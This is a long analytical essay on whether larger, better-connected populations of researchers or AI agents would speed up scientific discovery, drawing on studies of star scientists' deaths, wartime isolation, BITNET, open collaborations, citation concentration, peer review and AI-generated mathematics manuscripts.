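After a star died, their former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The gap widened with time, and after about five years the others' gain was large enough to offset the co-authors' losses. Total output over the whole period was 5.2 percent higher, but this estimate is imprecise. It also excludes the star's own papers, so it doesn't show whether the subfield produced more than it would have if the star had lived.

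The new papers were unusually influential. The number in the top 1 percent by citations rose by 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not increase. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central topics but drew on newer research and mostly did not build on the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that these papers overturned what the subfield already accepted. The papers seem to have changed its direction in many small ways.

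Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure, not because the stars used their power to keep them out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Subfields grew by 13 percent after the death of a star whose citation record was above average for the group, compared with about 4 percent for the rest. Growth also appeared weaker where the star's collaborators reviewed grants or where researchers in the subfield mostly worked with each other, but these differences could be due to chance.

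The outsiders already had careers, and if they gave up equally good work elsewhere to enter these subfields, science as a whole gained little. A comparison of subfields can't rule this out. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to disciplines that are organized differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

Even with those limits, the study is relevant to whether ordinary researchers can replace exceptional ones. The stars' collaborators could not make up for their absence, but other scientists entered and produced important work that might have appeared earlier if one person had dominated the field less. This is similar to how the laboratory groups settled on one promising line of research too soon, except that here reputation seems to have discouraged people from trying another.

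### The breakdown of international science

Wars can cut scientists off from each other while they all continue their research. During the First World War, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with those in Germany and the other Central Powers, and a boycott of Central scientists continued after the war. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger examined how this separation affected research.

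The researchers first checked that less knowledge was crossing borders. After 1914, scientists cited recent foreign research less often, and the titles of papers from different countries became less similar. The researchers then compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. This comparison helps separate the effect of losing foreign research from the war's other disruptions, which affected everyone's work, even that of scientists who never read a foreign journal.

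The scientists who had relied on foreign research became less productive relative to the others. They introduced fewer new scientific terms, and fewer of their new terms later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues report that the loss was twice as large for those who relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who relied on the top 3 percent. The most prolific scientists had the largest absolute declines. A summary of the study describes a sharp fall between 1914 and 1926 in research that earned a Nobel Prize nomination.

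People who cite the best research also tend to write influential papers. But according to a column on the study at VoxEU, an economics website, this could simply mean that leading scientists cite each other, as the founders of quantum physics did. The war is better evidence because it interrupted the flow of research for reasons unrelated to anyone's talent. One weakness is that scientists who depended on foreign work may have been in fields that the war harmed in other ways, for instance by diverting researchers to military problems.

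The end of Soviet isolation shows the same effect in reverse. American mathematicians had been able to read translations of many Soviet journals since 1949, but they often didn't. In January 1962, NASA announced that one of its satellites had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth, but Soviet rockets had detected the belt in 1959 and translated journals had already reported it. After 1990, the share of American citations that went to older Soviet papers rose 40 percent above its previous trend, according to Borjas and Doran, even though some of those papers had been available in English for decades.

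Conversation seems to have made the difference. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A visiting Soviet mathematician, Nicolai Reshetikhin, told him that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. So a result can be public and still not reach the people who could use it, which matters for any population that relies only on published results.

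### Prohibition and informal conversation

Inventors also exchange ideas outside laboratories and journals. Michael Andrews notes in a summary for the Cato Institute that these exchanges are hard to study because people rarely record them and inventive people may just enjoy each other's company. American states created a useful test in the early twentieth century when they banned alcohol and closed the bars where many men met. The state bans changed little in counties that were already dry.

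*Bar Talk* (Andrews, 2021) compared patents in counties that had allowed alcohol before a state ban with patents in counties that had always been dry. After the ban, the counties that had allowed alcohol had 8 to 18 percent fewer patents a year relative to the dry ones.

A ban also closed breweries and bars, which cost people jobs and may have hurt local business in general. To separate these effects from the loss of conversation, Andrews looked at women, who rarely went to saloons but lived in the same local economy. Marginal Revolution's *Saloons of Invention* (2021) reports that women kept patenting at similar rates in both kinds of county. Atlas Obscura's *How Prohibition Tossed a Wet Blanket on America’s Inventors* describes a much smaller decline for women than for men, and a smaller one for people with many patents, who often worked for companies and could talk to colleagues there.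 These patterns fit the loss of conversation better than a general economic decline, but they are not decisive, because few women patented at the time and the estimates for them are therefore noisy.

### When posts, journals and attention stay fixed

The effect of adding talented people to a field depends on whether the number of posts and the capacity to publish and read results grow too. Suppose a field has 100 paid posts and each holder produces one result a year. Ten people then arrive who can each produce four. If the field creates ten more posts, output rises from 100 results to 140. If the newcomers replace ten of the existing researchers, it rises only to 130. If journals and readers can handle only 100 results a year, the number used stays at 100, although the average result should be better.

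Mathematicians faced competition from Soviet émigrés in their own countries and from Soviet authors for journal space. In some countries few émigrés arrived, but mathematicians still had to compete for journal space, so Borjas and Doran could compare the two kinds of competition. They conclude that both reduced other mathematicians' output. They also point out that scientists can absorb only so much new work, so when many strong papers appear at once, reasonably good ones that would once have found readers go unread.

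In the ideas production function, this kind of crowding looks like a duplication exponent λ below 1, even if no two people work on the same problem. Researchers can avoid duplication by sharing their plans, but that does not relieve a shortage of posts or readers. They can relieve it only by adding posts or readers, or by moving into less crowded fields. Agents that did not need paid posts would still need someone to read and use their results.

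Such shortages can have lasting effects if the new people arrive suddenly. In American mathematics, individual losses were at least as large in 2000–2008 as in the 1990s, although universities had had years to adjust. Borjas and Doran argue that the losses lasted because academics who stop publishing for a few years rarely manage to start again.

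## Whether science and the internet already form such a population

The world's roughly ten million working scientists already look a lot like a large population of communicating, above-average agents. Most are more capable than the typical person, and journals, conferences and the internet connect them. Their work is already part of humanity's current rate of discovery, so they can't be the hypothetical faster population. But the resemblance matters because if researchers already share nearly everything useful, better communication would add little, and faster discovery would have to come from more researchers or more capable ones.

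### Humanity as one thinking system

The idea that humanity forms a single thinking system is older than the internet. In the 1930s H. G. Wells proposed a "World Brain", a constantly updated encyclopedia to serve as the whole planet's memory. The writer Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in 1982, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen later built a research program around it. The analogy compares web pages to neurons and the links between them to synapses. In 1996 Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed algorithms that would strengthen the links people followed most often, much as learning strengthens connections in a brain.

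The French philosopher Pierre Lévy made a less biological version of the argument in *Collective Intelligence* (1994). He argued that everyone knows something but nobody knows everything, so the whole of human knowledge exists only in humanity as a whole. He hoped that computer networks would let people find and use each other's skills as they needed them, though he described this more as a goal than as something already achieved.

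The most recent version, and the most relevant to AI, is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). It argues that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of living and working together, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people pass on knowledge so that no one had to rediscover it, and writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan beyond any member's lifetime. The paper's example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. Evans and his colleagues think the next leap will come from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

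They also see groups inside single AI systems. They cite a study in which some of them found that models trained to reason step by step produce something like a debate between several points of view, and that encouraging this debate made answers more accurate.

Evans and colleagues argue persuasively that human intelligence depends heavily on other people. Their history is less helpful on the speed of discovery, because they give no rates and populations often grew during the same periods that institutions improved. The scribe is also an awkward example, because a grain office can manage a harvest that no clerk understands without discovering anything.

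### Why Bostrom excludes the scientific community

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and explicitly excludes companies and the scientific community. Bostrom wrote that they can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and a single brain outperforms them in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

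They were disqualified because science is slow and awkward at many things that people do easily. Being made of parts didn't disqualify them, since the same definition allows a network of computers. However, a population can be good at research without being good at conversation, so we can't infer much from failing this test about how fast it could expand knowledge.

Bostrom's 2014 definition of a collective superintelligence includes groups, but present science doesn't meet it either, because he required performance far above anything that exists today. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, illustrates the limits of existing groups with the example of a company that can design every part of a smartphone but could never write an operating system in one minute, however many programmers it hired. It also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably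 have failed to invent general relativity. Nobody can test that guess, and the earlier arguments about replacing exceptional researchers apply to it.

Computer networks made communication much easier at some universities years before they did at others. Their spread is therefore more informative about how much science has already gained from being connected than these definitions, which can't settle the question.

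### What the first networks changed

BITNET was an early computer network that let academics exchange email and files and join mailing lists on almost 3,000 topics. It connected three American universities in 1981 and 365 by 1990. The directors of university computing centers, not the scientists, usually decided when to join. Researchers can therefore compare universities that joined early with those that joined late, because it is less likely that the early ones joined first due to pressure from unusually ambitious scientists.

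Agrawal and Goldfarb's *Restructuring Research* (2006) examined 16,495 papers from seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. Connection to BITNET increased collaboration between universities by about 40 percent on average. Middle-ranked universities gained most, mainly by working more with top-ranked ones. The effect was largest when the two were close together, even though email saves more effort when colleagues are far apart. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that email works best alongside meetings, which produce the shared ideas that a collaboration starts from. They also suggest that email let well-equipped laboratories run experiments and send the data elsewhere for analysis.

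The journals didn't publish more papers as the network grew, so the study shows a change in who worked with whom but not whether engineers discovered more. Two other studies come closer to measuring output.

Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 American institutions over 25 years. They recorded when each institution joined BITNET and when it adopted the domain name system, which gave computers addresses ending in ".edu" or ".com". Women, early- and mid-career scientists, and scientists outside the top institutions published more and found more new co-authors once they had access. Late-career scientists did not benefit. Research quality improved among early-career scientists and at top institutions. The published version, *The Impact of Information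 Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, used a sample of 3,114 scientists and also found that BITNET raised productivity.

Inventors at universities benefited too. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that joining BITNET added about 0.3 university patents a year for every 100,000 people living nearby. The gain came entirely from universities outside urban areas, and mostly from teams whose members had not worked together before. Corporate inventors without university connections, who could not use the network, patented no more than before, so a local economic boom is unlikely to explain the result.

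However, the average university patent received fewer citations after a university joined, and patents became more similar to existing ones. Total citations still rose, so the additional patents had some value, but they may have been less original than the ones universities would have produced anyway. Wernsdorf and colleagues also found that the additional patents used terms that were new to the region or to American patents as a whole, so they weren't just copies of local work.

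In all these studies, output or collaboration increased most among people who had been poorly connected. In 1985, a biologist at a leading university could already walk down the corridor and ask a colleague, while one at a small rural college often couldn't. Networks connected these isolated scientists to their peers, roughly as the end of Soviet isolation did for mathematicians. But a university can join a network only once, and after everyone has email, improving it won't bring in another group of isolated researchers.

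### Online journals, Wikipedia and remote teams

Better access to results may also lead researchers to read the same things. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), the sociologist James Evans, who later co-wrote the 2026 essay on agentic AI, examined a database of 34 million articles. As journals put more issues online, researchers cited newer articles and fewer different ones. Evans thought that search tools and links took readers quickly to the prevailing opinion. Readers who follow links tend to find what others already cite, rather than coming across forgotten work by accident as they would when leafing through printed volumes. This may speed up agreement, as it did in the fully connected laboratory groups, while reducing the range of ideas that people build on.

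Three information scientists, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), disputed this within months. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* found that the share of uncited papers had fallen and that citations had spread over more papers. It also pointed to evidence that researchers were citing older work than before. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a blog about academic publishing, noted that their method was simpler than Evans's and included counting how many papers it takes to account for 20, 50 or 80 percent of all citations.

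Both findings could be true. Evans studied how citations changed as particular journals went online, while his critics measured the trend across science as a whole. Online access could narrow what people read even as other changes spread citations more widely. In *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023) again found that citations had become less concentrated, mainly because of a decline in uncited articles. They attribute that decline to the growing importance of Asia and Europe in research.

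That explanation affects how we read the trend, because citations can become less concentrated without researchers turning away from the leading papers. This would happen if half of all papers went uncited in one decade, and in the next those papers got one citation each while the leading papers got as many as before. So there is good evidence that science did not become narrower overall when it went online, but weaker evidence that online access had no narrowing effect.

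An experiment with Wikipedia gives clearer evidence that easy access changes what scientists write. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2018), Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley commissioned articles on chemistry topics that the encyclopedia did not yet cover. They published a random half and held back the rest. Later journal papers became more similar in wording to the published articles than to the unpublished ones. Thompson and Hanley estimate that Wikipedia influences about one in every 300 words in related scientific papers. The journals that the articles cited also received more attention.

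Because the selection was random, this is unusually strong evidence of cause and effect. It also shows that a well-organized summary can add something even when the underlying papers are already public. But similar wording doesn't show that more was discovered, and a summary that everyone reads could have the narrowing effect Evans feared.

Networks have also let researchers work together remotely. In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu analyzed 20 million research papers and four million patent applications from the past half-century. Teams spread across several cities were less likely than teams in one place to produce breakthroughs, which they define as work that later researchers cite instead of the earlier work it built on. The difference appeared in every field and period they examined.

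Lin and colleagues also found that members of remote teams tended to collaborate on late, technical tasks such as analyzing data, while members of local teams more often developed ideas and designed the research together. This fits the BITNET results, in which email helped most when collaborators could also meet, and the decline in patents after Prohibition closed the saloons. The comparison is observational, though. A team may be spread across several cities because it is doing a large, routine project that was never likely to produce a breakthrough, and citation patterns are a debatable measure of originality.

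### Large open collaborations

Most researchers use networks to work with a few colleagues. Some projects have instead invited anyone to join, which makes them the closest thing so far to a deliberately organized population of thinkers.

In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against "the World" on a Microsoft website. More than 50,000 people took part. They had a day to vote on each move, after reading recommendations from four young players. One of them, Irina Krush, worked with people on an online forum to build a shared analysis of the game, and the voters usually followed her advice. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

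Many people can share the work of chess analysis, because they can explore different continuations and anyone can test a claim by looking for a better reply. But the team had to choose a single move by vote, and nobody could prove which move was best. Every vote counted equally, whether or not the voter had read the analysis, so the team depended on the crowd's willingness to trust its best analysts.

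Ten years later the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could do mathematics in the open. He chose the problem of finding a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics about patterns that must appear in any large enough part of a high-dimensional grid. Participants posted partial ideas as they had them. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably solved the problem. Twenty-seven contributors is a lot for a mathematics paper but very few compared with the number of people who could have joined in.

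Gowers's group called these collaborations Polymath projects, and a later one worked on gaps between prime numbers. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than 70 million. The project reduced this limit to 4,680. James Maynard, working alone, then found a different method that reduced it to 600, and the project used his method to reach 246. The limit gave participants a shared measure of progress, and they could look for improvements in each part of the proof. The group refined the results extremely well, but the two biggest advances came from individuals.

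Polymath projects also relied on people to read, check and combine what others had posted. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that the mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024 to try to remove that limit. It studied laws that an operation on two things, such as the addition of two numbers, can obey. Examples are the commutative law, x ∘ y = y ∘ x, and the associative law, (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z). For every pair among the 4,694 simplest laws, the participants asked whether an operation that obeys the first must also obey the second.

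The commutative law does not imply the associative law. Taking the average of two numbers, for example, is commutative but not associative. If we average 0 with 0 and then average the result with 4, we get 2. If we first average 0 with 4 and then average 0 with the result, we get 1.

More than fifty contributors in many countries had answered all 22,028,942 of these questions by April 2025. About 37 percent of the implications were true. Direct proofs of about 600,000 answers, less than 3 percent of the total, were enough to settle the rest, because if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third.

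Contributors could work on different methods without waiting for each other. Some searched small multiplication tables for counterexamples, and others ran programs that look for proofs. A contributor could claim a task by posting a comment, and software prevented duplicated work by blocking others from claiming it at the same time.

Everyone had to submit proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small, well-tested program checks every step, so fifty strangers did not have to trust each other's work or read all of it. They still had to check that each formal statement meant what its author intended, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Bolan and colleagues report that other large projects have adopted the system, including one to check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

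The last part of the work was much harder to divide. Perhaps two dozen of the false implications each needed a specially designed counterexample, and the hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean. A related question, about operations on finite sets, remained unsolved despite great effort. More people and computing power dealt quickly with millions of routine cases, but not with the few that needed a new idea.

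By a simple count, the project produced 22 million new mathematical facts in seven months, which illustrates why counting facts is a poor measure of knowledge. It also found some structures that seem interesting in their own right. For instance, one family of finite operations appears to exist only on sets whose size is a square number or twice a square, although nobody has proved this.

Bolan and colleagues say that the organizers picked the problem because it suited crowds and computers. Its questions were known in advance, contributors could answer them in almost any order, and a machine could check the answers with almost no effort. Most research has none of these advantages. A biologist who wants to know why a disease develops can't list all the subproblems at the start and may need years of experiments to find out whether an answer is right.

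### Where present science falls short

Science already resembles the imagined population in some important ways. It has millions of specialized researchers, and a result published in one country reaches readers everywhere within hours. It differs mostly in how much of their knowledge researchers can share and how freely they share it.

People take in information slowly. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every working day would get through about 5,000 papers of 6,000 words each in a year. That is only about one in 700 of the science and engineering articles published in 2024, and it would leave no time for research. Papers also leave out much of what their authors know, including practical skills and half-formed ideas, which seem easiest to pass on in conversation. Software agents might be able to share knowledge in ways that no human network does, by exchanging their working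 notes or even copying everything another agent has learned.

Researchers also have reasons not to share. Scientists get credit for publishing a discovery first, which encourages them to announce results quickly but keep unfinished work private. Companies keep valuable findings secret or patent them. Failures are especially likely to stay hidden. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed a set of approved survey experiments and found that those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found nothing, mostly because researchers never wrote up the failures. Other teams can then waste months repeating them. Agents owned by one organization would not need to compete for credit, though rival organizations might still keep secrets from each other.

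No one coordinates science as a whole. Funding agencies influence what people study, but several laboratories often pursue the same result without knowing it. Central coordination could leave unpopular ideas unexplored, though, whereas now thousands of people decide for themselves what deserves attention. A better system would prevent accidental repetition while leaving people free to disagree about what is worth trying.

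The largest shortfall is probably in the number of people free to do research. The world has ten million researchers, about one in 800 people. The careers of Olympiad contestants from poor countries suggest that many others have the ability but lack the schooling, money or opportunity. The number of researchers could grow a lot, but this would be expensive and slow, and many of the new researchers would be less able than the present ones.

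### Productivity growth since the internet

If networks helped scientists so much, we might expect faster economic growth. In the United States, output per hour of work grew by about 3 percent a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, roughly twice as fast as in the two decades before. Growth then fell back to about its earlier rate, even though far more people had fast connections. The economist John Fernald found that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that produce information technology or use a lot of it. This pattern suggests that firms had made a one-time improvement in how they worked, which then stopped adding to growth.

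Scientific research could have followed a similar course. Better communication raises the constant θ in the ideas production function. Suppose networks made every researcher 20 percent more productive all at once, with research effort growing at 4 percent a year, λ at 1 and β at 3.4. TFP growth would rise from about 1.2 to 1.4 percent a year. It would then fall to 1.3 percent over ten years and continue falling toward its old rate. Knowledge would end up four to five years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

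Nobody could reliably see such a change in the statistics, because TFP growth often varies by much more from year to year. New ideas can also take decades to affect what firms produce, and some benefits of the internet, such as a free encyclopedia, barely show up in measured output. So the lack of a lasting rise in productivity growth is consistent with the moderate gains in the BITNET studies.

It is much harder to reconcile with a very large gain. If the internet had made researchers ten times as productive, the same calculation gives TFP growth of about 12 percent a year at first and still about 3 percent a decade later. We would probably have noticed growth that fast, even with long delays.

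The internet may also have prevented a worse slowdown. But a one-time improvement of 20 percent would make up for less than four years of falling research productivity at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured for the US economy.

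## Limits set by learning, reading and checking

The internet can deliver a new result to every researcher within hours, but absorbing it takes much longer. Newcomers have to learn what earlier researchers found, working researchers have to read their colleagues' new work, and someone has to check that the results are right. If a population produces results faster than it can learn, read and check them, the extra results add little to the stock of usable, checked ideas.

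### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones behind the growth model discussed earlier) uses "the burden of knowledge" to mean the growing amount that newcomers have to learn. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”* (2009), he argued that people can respond by studying for longer or by mastering a narrower area. Those who specialize need teammates who know the rest. As the burden grows, inventors should therefore start later, specialize more and work in larger teams.

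In US patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century, the average age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade, and the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17 percent per decade. Inventors also became about 6 percent less likely each decade to switch fields between patents.

Each trend could have other causes. For example, email makes large teams easier to run, and a shortage of jobs can delay careers. But Jones's model makes a less obvious prediction that the patent data also fit. Fields with more accumulated knowledge should have larger teams and narrower specialists, but their inventors should not start later than inventors in other fields, because people would avoid a field that required more years of study for the same reward.

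In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones estimated that Nobel laureates and famous inventors began to make important contributions at about 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 by its end. They did not make up for the later start by producing more in later life. If a career ends at 65, starting at 31 instead of 23 shortens it by about a fifth, which can explain only a small part of the long fall in research productivity. If the burden of knowledge explains much more of the fall, it must be because narrower experts discover less.

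Adding people does not lighten the burden of learning, since everyone has to do their own. Faster discovery would add to it, because there would be more to learn by the time each student finished.

### Copying trained agents

AI systems could avoid most of this repeated learning, since each copy starts with what the original knew. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post about how far AI might surpass people, contrasts this with teaching, which rarely brings a student up to the level of an unusually accomplished person. The commenter also expects AI systems to merge what two minds have learned more easily than people do, although merging, unlike copying, would take some work.

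Copying could also pass on the practical knowledge that papers leave out. In *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, the physicist Qi (2026) points out that each new student now spends a long time rebuilding this knowledge, and suggests that researchers could publish an AI agent alongside a paper. A reader could ask the agent why the researchers chose an approximation, or have it rerun the analysis with a different assumption. Qi's essay is a forecast and does not measure how much of this knowledge such agents would retain.

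However, a copy starts with only what the original knew at the time. If a million copies work separately for a week and each learns a different useful lesson, every copy lacks the 999,999 lessons that the others learned. Developers can retrain the system on all of them, which takes time and computing power. Or the copies can read one another's notes, but then they have too much to read, as human scientists do. Qi says that AI needs both continuous learning and a diversity of ideas to play a meaningful role in original discovery, but copying reduces that diversity.

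Copying spreads false beliefs as faithfully as true ones. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent will notice which of the many things it knows are relevant to a problem. *How Smart Are Humans?* argues that finding the simplest explanation for a large body of data is computationally intractable, so even a very advanced system would have to take shortcuts and often miss things that look obvious in hindsight.

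Finally, people who want to understand or use what the agents discover still have to learn the subject at human speed.

### Crowded fields

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued that science is limited by recognition, not by a shortage of geniuses. He said that a field with N researchers can read only some fixed multiple of N papers a year. He also claimed that a model that ignores the quality of papers, and assumes that people mostly cite what others already cite, explains the distribution of citations almost perfectly. In his view, a few papers therefore get most of the attention however many good ones there are.

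The first part of this argument is weakened by the fact that the number of readers grows as fast as the number of papers. Suppose that each researcher writes two papers a year and reads 200. The average paper then has 100 readers, whether the field has 1,000 people or 100,000. The world's ten million scientists could together read every new science and engineering article if each read about a third of one. But each researcher in the larger field sees only 0.1 percent of its new work, compared with 10 percent in the smaller field, so the hard part is getting each result to the few people who could use it.

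Researchers who can't survey their whole field may rely on papers that everyone already knows. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans found this pattern in citations among 90 million papers from 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received about 9 percent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17 percent when it published 100,000. The most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields, and new papers rarely joined them.

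Chu and Evans concluded that adding papers to a large field can slow its progress, because readers are too overloaded to give a new idea the attention it needs to spread. This is plausible, but fields usually grow as they age, and an old field might have a stable set of leading papers because it has found good foundations. Citations also can't show whether the neglected papers deserved more attention.

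Some useful papers have gone unread. Another commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* cites the rectified linear unit, a simple function now common in neural networks. According to the commenter, a 2000 paper in *Nature* explained one of its main advantages, but researchers ignored the paper for about a decade, and the function became dominant only around 2015.

AI systems can already help researchers find existing results. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 model found existing papers that solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, had listed them as open because he didn't know of a solution. In 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved them itself. Finding overlooked solutions is still useful, because it could save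 researchers months of work finding them again.

### Whether easier discoveries came first

Others in the discussion of Bostrom's book thought that recognized discoveries had stopped increasing because earlier scientists had already made the easy ones. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the first experiments involved putting a flake on a surface and attaching a few wires. Within years, a publishable experiment meant stacking graphene and boron nitride in precise positions, wiring up the stack and then destroying the surface beneath it. He also said that the recognition argument seems to imply that discovery would continue at the same pace with the much smaller scientific workforce of the 1700s, which he found very doubtful.

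The first commenter replied that the habit of citing famous work explains both why fame is unequal at any one time and why recent scientists seem less eminent, while the order of discoveries explains only the second. A third participant observed that both explanations fit the known facts, so those facts can't show which is right.

Both explanations are probably partly right. If recognition is the main limit, AI agents that read widely and judge papers on their merits could speed up discovery a good deal without solving harder problems than people do now. If the main limit is that the remaining problems are harder, better reading would help much less.

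### The dispute over disruptiveness

Another way to look for a slowdown is to ask whether new papers still change the direction of research. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, used a citation measure called the CD index:

CD = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite its references but not the paper. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1, and one that leads readers back to them scores close to −1. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field between 1945 and 2010. Patents showed a similar decline. But the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed roughly constant, so the average fell because the number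 of other papers grew.

Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that faulty data caused the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, b and c are zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 once it has been cited. Most of these papers had references that the database had failed to record, and such gaps were more common for older papers.

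A made-up example shows how much missing references can matter. Suppose that papers with complete records always average 0.02 and papers without recorded references score 1. If 10 percent of early papers lack recorded references, the early average is about 0.12. If only 1 percent of later papers lack them, the later average is about 0.03. The average falls by three-quarters although the research has not changed.

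Park and his co-authors replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that disruptiveness still fell significantly when they excluded papers without references, and that their critics' own statistical model also showed a decline. They argued that the critics' dataset was worse than the original, with nearly three times as many papers without references.

The reply makes it hard to dismiss the whole decline as an error, but the objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline was as large as first reported. The index also falls when reference lists simply get longer, because this increases c. So the dispute is only weak evidence about whether science has become less original.

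### Peer review and replication

Peer review can in principle keep up with a growing population, because the people who write papers also review them. If each paper has four authors and needs three reviews, each author must do three-quarters of a review per paper, whether the field has a thousand researchers or a million. Strain comes when each researcher writes more papers. If a tool lets everyone write three times as many, everyone has three times as much reviewing to do and no more time to do it.

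Balazs Aczel and colleagues (2021) estimated in *A Billion-Dollar Donation* that researchers spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. Most reviewers read a paper for flaws and do not repeat the research.

Repeating published experiments is slow. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. *Challenges for Assessing Replicability in Preclinical Cancer Biology* (Timothy Errington and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project completed 50 of them, from 23 papers, after eight years. None of the papers described its experiments in enough detail for the team to design a repeat without more information. Where the original studies had reported a positive effect, the effect in the repeats was typically 85 percent smaller. Many published claims therefore may not count as checked knowledge, even after peer review.

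### AI-assisted papers

AI tools have increased the number of papers each researcher writes. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, examined about two million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024 for signs of AI-written text. After researchers began to use the tools, their output rose by 24 to 89 percent, depending on their field and background. The gains were largest for researchers at Asian institutions, many of whom had probably found writing in English slow. Some people may have adopted the tools because they already had several papers to finish, so the tools may not have caused the whole increase.

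The tools also made papers harder to judge. More complex writing went with a higher chance of later journal publication among papers without signs of AI text, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Editors and reviewers who had used polished prose as a rough sign of careful work could no longer rely on it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes the same difficulty in mathematics. Language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still have a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find.

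Kusumegi and colleagues also found that researchers who used AI cited a wider range of work, including newer and less famous papers. But in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 41 million papers in the natural sciences and found that AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5 percent narrower, and that scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less. Scientists who used AI still published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations.

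These results are compatible because the two studies covered different tools and outcomes. Kusumegi and colleagues looked at how authors who use writing tools cite other work, while Hao and colleagues looked at which topics authors work on when they use AI of any kind, including older methods for analyzing data. AI methods need plenty of data, so they may draw researchers toward topics that already have it. Part of the threefold difference in output also comes from differences between scientists who adopt AI and those who don't.

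### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics provides the clearest case so far of output that exceeds the capacity to review it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a collection of results from an unreleased model. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems and that the collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

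OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two depended on it, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. The company also revised 14 others. When manuscripts build on each other, one error can invalidate several of them, so counting papers overstates the number of independent results.

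Checking has gone much more slowly since then. In November, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, counted 719 remaining manuscripts and reported that about 42 percent of main results had a proof in Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from November 29, gives the same share and still mentions only three withdrawals. Even the 42 percent figure calls for some caution. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) sampled 38 of the families and found that 19 were labeled as having a formalized main result, but for two of these the inspection covered only part of the claim.

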